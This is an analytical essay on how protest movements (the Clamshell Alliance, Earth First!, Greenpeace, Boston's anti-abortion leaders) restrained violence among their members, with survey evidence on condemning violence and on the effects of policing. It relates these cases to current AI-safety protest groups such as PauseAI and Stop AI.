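Opponents of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire formed the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976. Its *Founding Statement* (1976) calls nuclear power "a mortal threat to people and the environment" and commits members to direct, nonviolent action. Police arrested 18 people at the first occupation of the site that August and 180 at the second.

Before the much larger occupation of spring 1977, organisers required everyone to attend a five- to seven-hour training session, according to Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). Participants then joined an affinity group, a small team whose members planned together and looked after each other. Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024), a participant's account, explains that this kept individuals from getting lost in the crowd. Organisers also gave their plans to the police and the power company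 beforehand.

The occupiers' handbook forbade running, moving around after dark, damaging property and breaking through police lines, and it required everyone to sit down in any confrontation. In training, people rehearsed handing troublemakers, such as someone cutting a fence, over to the police. These details come from *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), an attack on the Alliance in the anarchist newspaper Fifth Estate. Its author belonged to a Boston group that refused the training and asked to take part independently. Organisers denied the group legal help, information and a say in decisions. According to the newspaper, the Alliance's spokesman, Harvey Wasserman, later confirmed that it had excluded people, and told a critic who wanted a violent demonstration to hold his own.

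Members followed the rules through the mass arrests of 1977. The following year, after the Alliance had trained more than 5,000 people for another occupation, the state's attorney general offered the site for a legal rally instead. Local landowners, frightened by talk of violent outsiders, had begun to withdraw the land that protesters needed for camping. The coordinating committee accepted the offer without fully consulting local groups, although the Alliance's principles required it to. Around 18,000 to 20,000 people came, including many who would never have risked arrest, but some members felt betrayed.

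Members of the Clamshell Alliance also disagreed about whether protesters could cut the fence around the plant. According to the Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, by a committee member, both sides quoted the founding statement, which allowed "other means which put life before property". Some thought cutting a fence to stop a reactor put life before property. Others considered it violent, or thought it would lose them public support.

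The Alliance made decisions by consensus, so a few determined members could block anything. In March 1979, after a weekend of argument, members agreed to allow a 90% vote when they were deadlocked. In June they couldn't reach even that majority on a plan to cut the fence and wear helmets and gas masks. The plan's supporters formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75% vote to make decisions.

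In October 1979 about 3,000 of the Coalition's protesters tried to get through the fence, and 400 police officers drove them back with tear gas, water cannon and clubs. According to the Harvard Crimson's eyewitness report, *A Weekend at Seabrook* (1979), when officers came out from behind the fence, the protesters could have rushed them. The writer wondered whether that would be nonviolent and whether anyone would follow, and the crowd retreated. An attempt on a weekend in May 1980 also failed, with eight people hurt by the Sunday, according to Shipp's *New Hampshire thwarts occupation of nuclear site*. A former trainer recalls in NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* that the public now saw the state more favourably than the demonstrators.

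The ban on property damage did not end the demand for it, and the people who wanted to cut fences formed a splinter group, the Coalition. They kept the more important ban, on hurting people. Nothing suggests that they planned to injure anyone, so this ban had little to prevent in either group. In January 1980 the Alliance moved towards the Coalition's position. The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reports that members agreed to support any protest without "violence against people".

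Downey, who attended the Alliance's meetings, traces its nonviolence to how its members saw themselves. They thought a powerful industry was imposing nuclear power on ordinary people, and they wanted their own group to be free of domination. That belief ruled out both violence and leaders who could have settled the argument over the fence. By Downey's account, both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981.

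Clamshell Alliance's organisers enforced strict nonviolent discipline while still describing the danger of atomic energy in strong terms. The Alliance's *Declaration of Nuclear Resistance* (1977), adopted in revised form six months after the mass arrests, says that the plant could commit the region to a "suicidal path" and calls atomic energy an "assault on life itself". It also promises "uncompromising opposition" and a return to the site if construction continues. The language is, if anything, harsher than in 1976. The comparison can't show what effect the nonviolence rule had on the message, because the Alliance was committed to nonviolence from its founding.

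### Renouncing tree spiking

Judi Bari and her colleagues in northern California renounced tree spiking, a tactic their movement had long tolerated. In March 1990, almost three years after a spiked log injured the mill worker George Alexander, Bari shared a platform in Oregon with Gene Lawhorn, another mill worker. Lawhorn told the Earth First! activists present that spikes endangered workers' lives and that they should publicly renounce the tactic if they wanted workers as allies. About twenty activists discussed it with him afterwards and agreed.

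The activists announced the decision on 11 April. The statement by Northern California Earth First! (1990) called loggers and mill workers "our neighbors" and said they should be allies. This is an outgroup brake, since the activists stopped treating workers as enemies but still treated their employers as enemies. They did not mention Alexander, and attributed the change to what they had learned from workers. Darryl Cherney, one of the signers, added that the timber industry would lose a favourite piece of publicity.

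The groups' renunciation of tree spiking was limited. Cherney said they would ask people not to spike trees but would not condemn those who did, and that they might reverse the decision if the forests' situation got worse. They would keep selling Dave Foreman's sabotage manual, with a disclaimer, and they still approved of damaging machinery. Because Earth First! had no formal membership, they couldn't bind anyone outside their own region and southern Oregon, where other groups made a similar announcement.

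Bari was also an organiser for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union whose local branch included employees of three timber companies. The best account of what the renunciation gained is partisan. *The Secret History of Tree Spiking, Part 3* (That Green Union Guy, 2015), written for the union's environmental caucus, reports that the workers most sympathetic to Earth First! welcomed the renunciation. That is nearly circular, because sympathetic workers were the most likely to welcome it. Lawhorn is better evidence, because he had once sided with the timber companies against environmentalists and he became a committed member of Earth First!

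Much of the old leadership was hostile. The movement's journal printed the statement under a note that some members were "confused or dismayed", and told readers whom to write to for a letter opposing it. Foreman, who supported spiking and disliked the new emphasis on workers, resigned from Earth First! that year. In September, the Earth First! Journal (1990) printed Paul Watson's defence of spiking alongside a reply by Lawhorn. Watson wrote that anyone who destroyed a tree had "murdered a sacred citizen of this planet", and called loggers, the people Bari wanted to protect, "pathetic foot-soldiers".

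The rule against tree spiking may have prevented little. That Green Union Guy maintains that local Earth First! members had never spiked trees, and nobody has established who spiked the log that hurt Alexander. He also says that most branches elsewhere gave up the tactic after 1990 without renouncing it. If so, the statement renouncing it was not the only reason for its decline.

That summer, Bari and Cherney held Redwood Summer, a series of protests against logging at which they prohibited all sabotage of equipment. On 24 May, while they were still organising the protests, a bomb exploded in Bari's car and injured them both. Nobody has been convicted of planting it. The bombing gave their supporters a strong motive for revenge, but the protests went ahead and there is no known case of retaliation.

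Before 1990, Earth First! had neither condemned nor condoned tree spiking. When Bari and her colleagues renounced it that year, they softened the message towards loggers but accused timber companies of the "routine maiming and killing of mill workers", which they said the companies coldly calculated as a cost of doing business. A listener who took that accusation literally might have turned against executives instead of loggers, though nobody is known to have attacked an executive because of it.

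### Greenpeace and Paul Watson

Watson had been through a similar dispute thirteen years earlier. He was an early member of Greenpeace, whose crews steered small boats between whalers and whales and were supposed never to use force. In March 1977, during a protest against the seal hunt on the ice off eastern Canada, he took a sealer's club and threw it into the water, along with some pelts. Greenpeace's directors thought he had broken their rule. By the organisation's account, they voted him off the board by eleven to one, with Watson casting the only vote against. Watson has said he chose to leave.

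Paul Watson founded the organisation that became the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society. In 1979 he rammed the whaling ship *Sierra* off Portugal with its crew aboard. In 1986 two of his activists sank two empty whaling ships in Reykjavik harbour and left a third alone because a watchman was on it. In later campaigns, crews threw glass bottles of acid at Japanese whaling ships, and in 2013 an American appeals court called such tactics piracy.

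Ramming a crewed ship is violence whatever the captain intends, unlike sinking an empty one, which is a property attack. Greenpeace's rule therefore seems to have moved violence to another group. The rule probably didn't create Watson's appetite for confrontation, since that appetite was the reason for the vote. But the directors are unlikely to have let him ram a ship in Greenpeace's name, and once he had his own organisation he did not need their permission. Sea Shepherd's activists also set a limit by taking care not to kill, and its campaigns are not known to have killed anyone.

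Some of the people Watson attracted went further in other groups. Rod Coronado, one of the two men who sank the ships in Reykjavik, later went to prison over a 1992 fire at a Michigan State University laboratory, which was part of an Animal Liberation Front campaign. Watson broke with Sea Shepherd in 2022, complaining that its leaders wanted to avoid confrontation, and started another organisation.

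After he left, Greenpeace kept campaigning to end commercial whaling and the killing of seal pups, and in 1983 the European Community banned imports of the pups' skins. The directors evidently didn't think a strict rule on tactics required them to ask for less, though aims are a cruder measure of this than wording.

### Who restrains the people outside?

Strict entry rules work because organisers can turn people away. The Clamshell Alliance could promise the police a peaceful occupation in 1977 only because it had refused to admit people who rejected the training. PauseAI can likewise vouch for volunteers who have signed its agreement. But the people most likely to refuse these conditions are often the angriest, and after they leave, nobody in the group has much influence over them.

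What people do after leaving or being expelled from a movement seems to depend on where they go. The fence cutters at Seabrook left together, kept habits they had learned in the Alliance, and still ruled out injuring people. Watson built an organisation that was rougher than Greenpeace but still had a limit. Combat 18 already valued fighting, so its members could find approval for violence within the group. Sam Kirchner, whom Stop AI expelled, apparently went off alone. These cases suggest that expelling one isolated person may be more dangerous than losing a whole faction, unless the faction already admires violence. But there are only four of them, and organisers expelled or lost these people because of how they already behaved. They might have done the same things, or worse, if they had stayed.

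Keeping members who argue for force is also risky. They may win others over by arguing for it repeatedly, and they can use the group's money, contacts and reputation. Other members may also have to consider their own safety, as Stop AI's did. The experiments on extreme protest suggest that a movement known to tolerate violence may lose public support.

Consensus gives dissenters a reason to stay, since nobody can outvote them, but it can also prevent a group from reaching decisions. The sociologist Kretschmer cites research in which groups with flat structures split more easily than those with central authority, and gives the Clamshell Alliance as one example. At Greenpeace, however, central authority caused a split because it let the directors remove Watson.

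Open forums reach people whom a strict group would turn away, or who would never apply. Moderates could put their arguments to militants in *Arkangel* because militants had founded it and read it. A magazine run by pacifists would probably have had few such readers. But editors and moderators can do very little about what an author does after they reject a message. PauseAI's moderators could warn Daniel Moreno-Gama about a message, but nobody there seems to have known him well.

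Some groups let anyone talk but restrict who may act. The Clamshell Alliance held a legal rally that anyone could attend, but it would not let people occupy the site without training. PauseAI's server is open to the public, but its American volunteers have to accept rules. But outsiders ignore the difference, as they did when they called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. Organisers who fear that kind of publicity have a reason to ban anyone who posts something ambiguous, but a banned person can keep reading elsewhere, perhaps where nobody will argue with him.

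## Condemnation, dialogue with opponents and warnings to targets

John Salvi killed two receptionists at abortion clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts, on 30 December 1994. He belonged to no anti-abortion group, so no group could have expelled him or made him sign a code of conduct. After the killings, abortion opponents around Boston could only try to influence people they did not control. The city's Catholic archbishop asked for a halt to protests outside clinics. In autumn 1995, three anti-abortion leaders began meeting secretly with three supporters of abortion rights.

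### Cardinal Law's appeal

Cardinal Bernard Law cancelled a vigil planned for New Year's Eve and asked Catholics to stop praying outside clinics. A week after the shootings, he gave his reasons in *Cardinal Law's Statement Asking For A Moratorium on Pro-Life Demonstrations*. He wanted to avoid "anything which might engender anger or some other form of violence", and offered scheduled prayer at one church in each of the archdiocese's five regions instead. He said that prudence sometimes means giving up something good, without conceding anything about abortion or saying that the protests had been wrong.

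Some activists derided Cardinal Law's appeal to Catholics to stay away from clinic rallies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Killings Spur Move to Stem Abortion Clinic Violence*. But a state spokesman for Operation Rescue conceded that controversial tactics had probably stopped working. William Cotter, a local leader of the group, disagreed with Law but asked his followers to comply for now, The Virginian-Pilot's *Cardinal Asks Catholics to Sidestep Clinic Rallies* (1995) reported.

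If they complied with the appeal, they did not do so for long. On 14 January, according to *Memoirs of a Clinic Defender* (2002), the diary of a volunteer who escorted patients, Cotter and two others were outside one of the clinics Salvi had attacked, and 16 protesters were outside the other. On 11 February the diarist counted 50 at the second clinic. The largest crowd he had noted in 1994 was 27. These are one opponent's rough counts, but they give no sign that the appeal kept protesters away.

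Other bishops disagreed about whether to follow Law. The Anchor's *Sorrow dominates Church reactions to clinic murders* (1995) reports that the bishop of Manchester, New Hampshire, where Salvi had lived, also asked for a temporary halt, while the bishop of Camden, New Jersey, issued guidelines for peaceful protest. Cardinal John O'Connor of New York said in a homily, *Cardinal O'Connor's Response to Violence at Abortion Clinics*, that he would suspend prayer vigils only if clinics suspended abortions. He also repeated an earlier plea: "If anyone has an urge to kill an abortionist, kill me instead."

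According to the Catholic League, which campaigns against hostility to the Church, Planned Parenthood ran a newspaper advertisement that blamed both cardinals for the killings and asked how many more murders it would take to get a permanent national moratorium. Law's request didn't go far enough for his opponents, and it also annoyed some of his own side, who thought it conceded too much.

### The Boston talks

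Law and the governor of Massachusetts had also called for talks between the two sides. The Public Conversations Project, a Boston group that runs dialogues on divisive issues, consulted local leaders for months and then invited six women to four confidential meetings. The women first met on 5 September 1995 and kept meeting for nearly five and a half years. After more than 150 hours of conversation, they revealed the meetings in a *Boston Globe* article, *Talking with the Enemy* (Fowler, Gamble and colleagues, 2001).

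The abortion-rights participants were Nicki Nichols Gamble, head of the Massachusetts Planned Parenthood organization whose clinic Salvi had attacked first; Melissa Kogut, head of the state's main abortion-rights lobby; and Anne Fowler, an Episcopal priest. The anti-abortion participants were Madeline McComish, president of Massachusetts Citizens for Life; Frances Hogan, a lawyer who led Women Affirming Life; and Barbara Thorp, director of the archdiocese's anti-abortion office.

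The organisers wanted the women to speak openly, learn to respect each other, calm the public argument and make another shooting less likely. They did not ask for compromise. Each woman spoke for herself, not her organisation. The rules forbade interrupting, grandstanding and personal attacks, and nobody could reveal the meetings unless all six agreed on how to do it. The women also promised not to argue for their cause, which some still found agonising years later. Hogan kept hoping that the others would change their minds about abortion, but she was not allowed to try to persuade them.

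The women spent much of their early effort on word choice. They listed "hot buttons", phrases that made it hard for one of them to think or listen. The abortion-rights leaders named "murderers" and comparisons with genocide or the Holocaust. Their opponents named "products of conception" and "termination of pregnancy", which they thought hid a killing. The abortion-rights leaders could not accept "unborn baby" and their opponents could not accept "fetus", so they settled uneasily on "human fetus". Gamble never agreed to call the others "pro-life", because she considered her own cause pro-life too. Thorp put up with this but said it angered her.

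Some of the new language reached the public. Hogan told a radio interviewer that she believed abortion was killing but did not call it murder. She added that milder language was better politics because it reached people who had not listened before. Around the first anniversary of the shootings, a *Globe* reporter who knew nothing of the meetings answered the question of whether activists had lowered their voices with "a qualified yes, at least among some activists". The talks can't explain all of that change, because the women had been meeting for only four months of that year.

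In February 1996, with Salvi's trial approaching, Donald Spitz, the Army of God's spokesman, said he planned to come to Boston to support what he had called Salvi's "righteous deed". McComish wrote him a letter, which Hogan and Thorp also signed, saying that his statements about violence ran counter to everything their movement stood for and that "you are not welcome in Massachusetts". Spitz and several allies objected and suggested that she was betraying the cause, but he did not come.

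All six women wrote that they had become firmer in their views about abortion.

### How much the talks prove

The participants hoped to prevent another shooting, but nobody can tell whether they did. Massachusetts had no more clinic murders, and National Catholic Reporter's *Reducing angry rhetoric helped abortion dialogue* suggests that calmer language may have helped end that period of violence. But only two lethal attacks on abortion providers occurred nationwide during the talks, both in 1998, so almost any state would have had none even without such talks.

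Researchers did not follow a similar city where nobody held talks. The nearest comparison, Buffalo, New York, is discouraging. The non-profit Search for Common Ground began running abortion dialogues there in 1992 and later held workshops in 20 cities, according to Patterson, in *Talk fosters pro-life, pro-choice civility*. In 1998 James Kopp murdered the Buffalo doctor Barnett Slepian, which the blog Health Care Organizational Ethics (2009) cites as a reminder that even the deepest dialogue has limited effects. There is no sign that Kopp took part in these conversations, and moderate people who agree to meet their opponents are unlikely to include anyone planning a murder.

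Nearly everything known about what happened in the Boston meetings comes from the women and their facilitators, who had invested years in them. Laura Chasin, one of the facilitators, said the participants stopped demonising the other side in public. The Christian Science Monitor's later *Lessons of Boston's secret abortion talks* (2022) makes the more modest claim that Boston activists toned their rhetoric down "a bit".

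The claim about firmer convictions also deserves some suspicion. Before the first meeting, Hogan worried that she would cause a scandal if people thought she saw abortion as a question on which reasonable people could differ. Leaders with that worry had good reason to tell their supporters that their views had not softened. Still, they stayed in the movement, and Hogan kept saying on the radio that abortion was killing. A few such people are enough to support the narrower claim that someone can drop the word "murderer" and keep the belief behind it.

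### Experiments on leaders' statements

The political scientists Lilliana Mason and Nathan Kalmoe tested whether leaders can lower support for violence by speaking against it. They and their colleagues summarised the results in *Statement for the Record* (2023) for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol. In the first two surveys, some people read one short quotation from Donald Trump or Joe Biden rejecting violence, while others read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about political violence.

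| Survey | Statement | Support for violence without it (points) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Trump or Biden, against all political violence | 10 | 3 |
| October 2020 | Trump or Biden, against all political violence | 18 | 6 |
| June 2021 | Senator Mitch McConnell, condemning the Capitol attack | About 10 | 2.5 |
| June 2021 | Sean Hannity of Fox News, against openly carrying guns at protests | About 10 | 2 |

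A single quotation reduced measured support for violence by between a fifth and a third. In the 2019 and 2020 surveys, the drop was largest among people who identified most strongly with their party, who had also been the most supportive of violence.

Oddly, though, a statement by the other party's leader influenced people about as much as one by the leader of their own party. If people were obeying a leader they admired, Democrats should have ignored Trump. The quotations may have reminded people of a rule they already accepted, in which case almost any speaker would have had the same effect. Or the respondents may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, since the questions came right after the quotation. The baselines of 10 and 18 points also probably include many careless answers of the kind Westwood and his colleagues found.

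A much larger experiment found smaller effects. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and dozens of other researchers, involved 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Support for partisan violence averaged 10.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 among people who received no treatment. Five of the 25 treatments lowered it, by 2.8 points at most.

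Two of the five used political leaders, but neither tested condemnation by itself. The Fulcrum's *In the Aftermath of Assassinations, Let's Show That Americans Overwhelmingly Disapprove* describes both. In one, people read an invented article in which their own party's leader condemned violence, along with a statistic that at least 90% of the party's members did not support it. The other used a real advertisement in which two rivals for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result.

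The statistic may explain much of the effect. In separate experiments, people's support for violence fell by 34% to 44% after they learned how little the other party's members supported it or were willing to engage in it, according to Good Authority's *How can the U.S. help prevent more political violence?* (2022). In one of those studies, the reduction lasted at least a month. An organiser could try something similar by surveying members and publishing the share who reject violence, if that share is high.

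Two other treatments reduced hostility towards the opposing party but did not reduce support for violence. In one, people wrote about their friends in the other party, and in the second, they were shown the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain. The affection that grew between the six women in the Boston talks may therefore have mattered less for safety than the letter to Spitz.

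### Condemning, ruling out and predicting failure

A leader who waits for an attack before speaking has to talk about the victims and may weaken the message in doing so. After Salvi's attack in Brookline, a spokeswoman for the National Right to Life Committee told The Christian Science Monitor, "We are as saddened by these deaths as those of babies within the clinics". She was condemning Salvi, but a listener who already thought the clinics were killing babies could have agreed with all of her sentence.

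In November 1994, a month before the shootings, American Catholic bishops declared that they opposed "both the violence of abortion and the use of violence to oppose abortion", as quoted in The Anchor's *Bishops' statement on Roe v. Wade anniversary* (1995). Salvi attacked anyway. After his arrest, he said he wanted to become a priest if a jury acquitted him. A spokesman for the bishops called him "deeply disturbed". His case shows that a clear rule can fail to stop a man in that condition, but it is little evidence of how such a rule affects anyone else.

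The experiments can't show whether condemning a particular attack, as McConnell did, works better than rejecting violence in general, as Trump and Biden did, because the surveys took place in different years and started from different levels of support. Stating a rule against violence early has one practical advantage, because nobody yet has to choose between the rule and a friend in jail.

One treatment in the megastudy, "Political violence inefficacy", evidently argued that violence would fail, and it was not among the five that lowered support. Most participants already rejected violence for other reasons, so this argument may have given them nothing new. It could matter more to the few people who are seriously considering force and think it would work.

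Another treatment warned participants of a catastrophe, that American democracy could collapse. It reduced their support for undemocratic practices, and few treatments did so more effectively. But Voelkel and colleagues ranked it last of the 25 at reducing support for violence. This doesn't mean that the warning made anyone more violent, but it suggests that frightening people about a disaster won't turn them against violence unless the speaker also addresses violence directly.

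### Who is likely to listen

For *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024*, Wintemute, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 8,185 American adults and found that 3.7% thought it very or extremely likely that they would be combatants if a large-scale conflict broke out. The researchers asked this group whose urging would make them unlikely to fight.

Family members would persuade 44.5% of the group, a respected religious leader 30.5%, an elected official or other public figure 26.3%, a news or social media source 23.6%, and friends 23.4%. The group was small, so the differences among the last four could be due to chance. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds, and someone who imagines joining one side in a civil war is in a different position from someone planning to attack a scientist alone.

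More than half said that even their families could not dissuade them. Paul Hill defied his church's elders, and Spitz's circle treated McComish's letter as treachery. A leader's condemnation will mostly sway people who still respect the leader, and a likely attacker may no longer be one of them.

A statement condemning violence may have a more useful effect on the people around a potential attacker than on the attacker himself. Mason and colleagues expect most Americans who approve of violence never to commit any, but think these people are unlikely to discourage a friend or relative who is considering it. If the statement persuades a sister or housemate that violence is wrong, that person might object or tell somebody.

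### Warning the target

As the three anti-abortion leaders in Boston came to trust Gamble, they alerted her whenever they saw a possibility of imminent physical danger. Fowler and colleagues call this a "hot line". Gamble said it moved her to know that people on the other side were concerned about her safety. Any abortion opponent could have written the letter to Spitz without taking part in dialogue, but the hot line probably depended on the meetings, because a stranger who phones a clinic to warn of a possible attack sounds much like someone making a threat.

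Stop AI had no such relationship with the companies it warned about Sam Kirchner, and some of its members had blocked OpenAI's doors. But it could cite an alleged assault and Kirchner's remark about nonviolence. Most people who worry about someone in their movement have less evidence, such as the bad feeling one activist had about Paul Hill months before he killed anyone, and police can do little with that.

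Activists who report a comrade risk losing their own side's trust. The Boston participants kept their meetings secret partly because they feared for their reputations among their supporters. Suspicion between the camps was also reasonable, because around 1989 the volunteers who defended Brookline's clinics had "moles" inside Operation Rescue, according to *Memoirs of a Clinic Defender*. A blockader who learned that his leaders were friendly with Planned Parenthood's president might well have taken them for informers. Stop AI also suffered outside the movement, because critics used Kirchner's disappearance as evidence against its message.

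Reporting could also do harm if it became routine. Members who expect a colleague to pass on every angry remark will stop confiding in anyone, and friends would lose their chance to hear about a plan. The Boston leaders seem to have avoided this by reporting only physical danger, a limit that also reduces false alarms. They did not promise to tell Gamble about protests, or about people who merely admired Salvi.

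Nobody has counted how often activists warn a target or the police about someone in their own movement. A successful warning may be hard to recognize, because the only visible result may be that no attack happens. Spitz, for example, never attacked anyone, but may only have wanted to hold up a sign.

### Which parts of a message can change

The anti-abortion leaders in Boston went on saying that every abortion kills a child, and they became no less sure of it. Abortion opponents describe a harm they believe is already happening, so these leaders had no forecast to hedge. Their experience therefore can't show what would happen if a movement lowered its estimate of a future disaster.

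These anti-abortion leaders changed how they described their opponents and what they asked of their supporters. By distinguishing "killing" from "murder", Hogan could still say that abortion kills a fetus without accusing the doctor of murder. Law kept his moral claim but asked people to pray somewhere else. Operation Rescue's Randall Terry changed even less. In a passage quoted by the free-market think tank FEE, he still described blockades as life-saving but asked whether it was logical "to leap from non-violent life saving activities to lethal force".

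Describing opponents differently is not enough by itself. Hill's argument depended on the claim that an abortion kills an innocent person, so it works just as well if the doctor is sincerely mistaken and nobody calls him a murderer. Someone who accepts "killing" in place of "murder" can still conclude that he may use force to prevent it. McComish addressed that conclusion directly in a letter telling a man who had praised a killer to stay away.

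Campaigners who think human extinction is likely can't honestly call it unlikely to keep their listeners calm, though they can admit uncertainty where they have it. They can also stop calling engineers murderers without changing their forecast, give frightened people something lawful to do, and say plainly that force is forbidden.

Some listeners will take milder language as a sign of weaker belief. Hogan feared this before the first meeting, and people on social media drew the same conclusion after the attack on Sam Altman's home. A leader can respond by repeating the warning in full alongside the condemnation, as O'Connor did when he offered his own life in place of a doctor's and then refused to call off his vigils.

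## Policing, law and the causes of decline

Clinic blockades, environmental arson and the intimidation of animal researchers all became rarer around the time that governments cracked down on them. Activists were also quarrelling, tiring and changing their minds in those years. The timing doesn't show which of these factors mattered most, but it can rule out some explanations, because a law can't have caused a decline that came before it.

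### Clinic blockades and the FACE Act

President Clinton signed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act on 26 May 1994. The Act made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction against people who provide or seek abortions, or to damage a clinic. Peaceful obstruction carries up to six months in prison for a first offence and 18 months for a later one. The table gives the National Abortion Federation's counts for the years around its passage.

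| Year | Blockades | Arrests | Arrests per blockade | Murders | Attempted murders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 41 | 3,885 | 95 | 0 | 2 |
| 1992 | 83 | 2,580 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1993 | 66 | 1,236 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| 1994 | 25 | 217 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 1995 | 5 | 54 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The Act probably finished off a tactic that was already failing. Blockades fell by four-fifths in its first full year, but the crowds had shrunk before Congress passed it. Police arrested an average of 95 people per blockade in 1991 and 19 in 1993. Blockaders had even won a case in January 1993, when the Supreme Court ruled that clinics could not use an old civil rights law against them. But clinics could still win injunctions and damages on other grounds, and Michael Griffin's murder of David Gunn that March may have deterred people from joining crowds outside clinics.

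The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act did not stop the killings at once, and neither did the movement's condemnation of Paul Hill. All four murders of 1994 came after Clinton signed the act. After that year, nobody murdered a provider until 1998. By the end of 1995, federal marshals had guarded clinics, Hill was on death row and the Boston leaders had begun their talks. Any of these might have helped, but Hill and John Salvi, who had committed all four murders, were both in custody. With so few killers, the yearly figures can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of locking up two men.

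Comparing places avoids some of these problems. In *The Impact of State Laws Protecting Abortion Clinics and Reproductive Rights on Crimes Against Abortion Providers* (2007), the criminologists William Pridemore and Joshua Freilich tested whether clinics reported fewer crimes in states with stronger protective laws. They found neither fewer crimes, which would have suggested deterrence, nor more, which would have suggested a backlash. The FACE Act applied in every state, so their comparison can't measure its effect, and murders are too rare for a study like this to detect an effect on them.

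In January 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to bring new abortion-related FACE cases only in extraordinary circumstances. Blockades increased that year, as one would expect if the Act had been deterring people. But President Trump's pardons that January also returned some experienced blockaders to the movement, which may explain part of the increase.

### Operation Backfire

Operation Backfire was an FBI investigation of a cell in the American West that had carried out attacks in the names of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front. Members of the cell had set the fires at Vail in 1998. The first arrests came on 7 December 2005, and in 2007 an Oregon court sentenced ten people to between three and 13 years in prison.

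The last arson in the case dates from October 2001, four years before the arrests, so the arrests can't explain why the cell stopped. One member, Daniel McGowan, had left after a May 2001 fire at an Oregon tree farm whose poplars the arsonists wrongly believed were genetically engineered. The attacks of 11 September made sabotage look far worse to the American public and far riskier to anyone planning it. The Earth Liberation Front made no public renunciation like Judi Bari's, so if the movement restrained itself, it did so mainly through private decisions such as McGowan's.

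The arrests may have had more effect on other activists. Small cells were supposed to limit what an arrested member could betray, but one former member of this cell agreed to record conversations with his old comrades, and the case grew from those recordings. Anyone who had set a fire with friends now had reason to fear that one of them would inform. People using the Front's name still burned new houses near Seattle in 2008 and toppled radio towers north of the city in 2009.

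Even a complete yearly count of arsons would be hard to interpret. The cell had set a large share of the most damaging early fires, so its breakup in 2001 would lower the later totals whatever the police did. The most expensive fire, in San Diego, came in 2003. By then the cell had broken up, but the FBI had arrested almost none of its members.

### Britain and the Huntingdon convictions

In July 2005, two new offences meant to protect animal research took effect in Britain under the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act. One covered unlawful acts or threats meant to make a supplier or customer stop doing business with a laboratory, and the other covered intimidation of anyone connected with a laboratory. Each carried up to five years in prison.

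The courts and police had acted against the protesters before the Act. Huntingdon won a High Court injunction in 2003 that kept protesters away from its employees' homes, and in 2004 the police set up a national unit to deal with this kind of extremism. Gladys Hammond's body was stolen that October. The pharmaceutical industry counted fewer home visits and less property damage in 2005 than in 2004, even though the Act's new offences applied for only half of 2005. The injunction, the police unit and public disgust at the theft are each more likely than the Act to have started the decline.

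In May 2007 police raided addresses across the country and arrested 32 people. In January 2009 a court sentenced seven organisers of the Huntingdon campaign to between four and 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. That offence is much older than the 2005 Act and carries a maximum of 14 years, so prosecutors did not need the Act for their most important case. The convictions removed the people who ran the campaign, which closed in 2014.

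Some of the violence may have moved abroad, which would look like a success in British figures. In August 2009 arsonists burned an Austrian hunting lodge that belonged to the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company that activists accused of dealing with Huntingdon.

The British case also suggests that the effects of policing and of moderate activists may not be separable. The police made activists afraid of prison, and the moderates, who wanted to win over the public, gave them an honourable way to act on that fear. Frightened activists might have gone further underground without the moderates, who might themselves have lost the argument without the police.

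### Does repression raise or lower violence?

Many researchers believe that punishing a whole community for the acts of a few creates new attackers, while prosecuting the guilty reduces violence. The statistical evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second.

In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte tested six British measures, from a curfew in 1970 to the shooting of three unarmed IRA members in Gibraltar in 1988. They estimated how the risk of a new attack changed after each measure, and overall they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. The only measure that preceded a significant fall in attacks was hardly targeted. In July 1972 the army sent thousands of troops into districts of Belfast and Derry that the IRA had controlled.

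In *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (2012), Dugan and Erica Chenoweth studied Israeli policy towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Repressive actions either had no clear relationship with later attacks or preceded an increase in them, while conciliatory actions generally preceded a decrease.

Governments tend to crack down when they expect trouble, so violence may rise after a crackdown that did not cause it. Both studies also concern armed organisations with broad support in a divided society. An arrest in Belfast could anger a neighbourhood that fed and hid the gunmen. The findings may apply less to Daniel Moreno-Gama, whom nobody was hiding.

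The closest comparison from a single-issue movement is qualitative. The sociologist Dieter Rucht found that governments avoided the worst escalation when they responded early to opponents of nuclear power with talks and concessions, and faced more radical protest when they dismissed or repressed them. But officials are also more likely to offer talks to a movement that is already calm.

### Protecting targets and listening to critics

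Mauro Lubrano argues that governments should establish how many attacks occur, make power and data networks able to survive the loss of any one site, protect the people most likely to be targeted, and engage with lawful critics while breaking up violent networks. Lubrano writes that treating opposition to technology as a security threat "amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions", who already say that technology serves surveillance and control.

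Protection doesn't require anyone to predict who will attack. A guard or a second power line helps even if the attacker is unknown to organisers and police. But protection can also shift the danger to other people, because an attacker who can't get near a famous executive may choose a researcher or a city councillor, and few of them have guards.

Engaging with critics is harder to evaluate. The Lowy Institute cites the Luddites, who first asked for negotiations and regulation; some broke machines only after those efforts repeatedly failed. Listening might have prevented that, but only if it gave the weavers and knitters some of what they wanted. If a government holds hearings on AI and changes nothing, a frightened person could become more convinced that lawful action is useless.

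### The case for closer monitoring

Officials and threatened companies reply that waiting for a crime means waiting until someone is hurt. According to The Washington Times, the US government promises in its 2026 counterterrorism strategy to find violent political groups, including anarchists, "map them at home" and "identify their membership". Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Emerge as Vulnerable Targets* (2026) reports that the FBI has increased its contact with data centre owners, and that experts told a House subcommittee the government should do more to recognise the damage an attack could cause.

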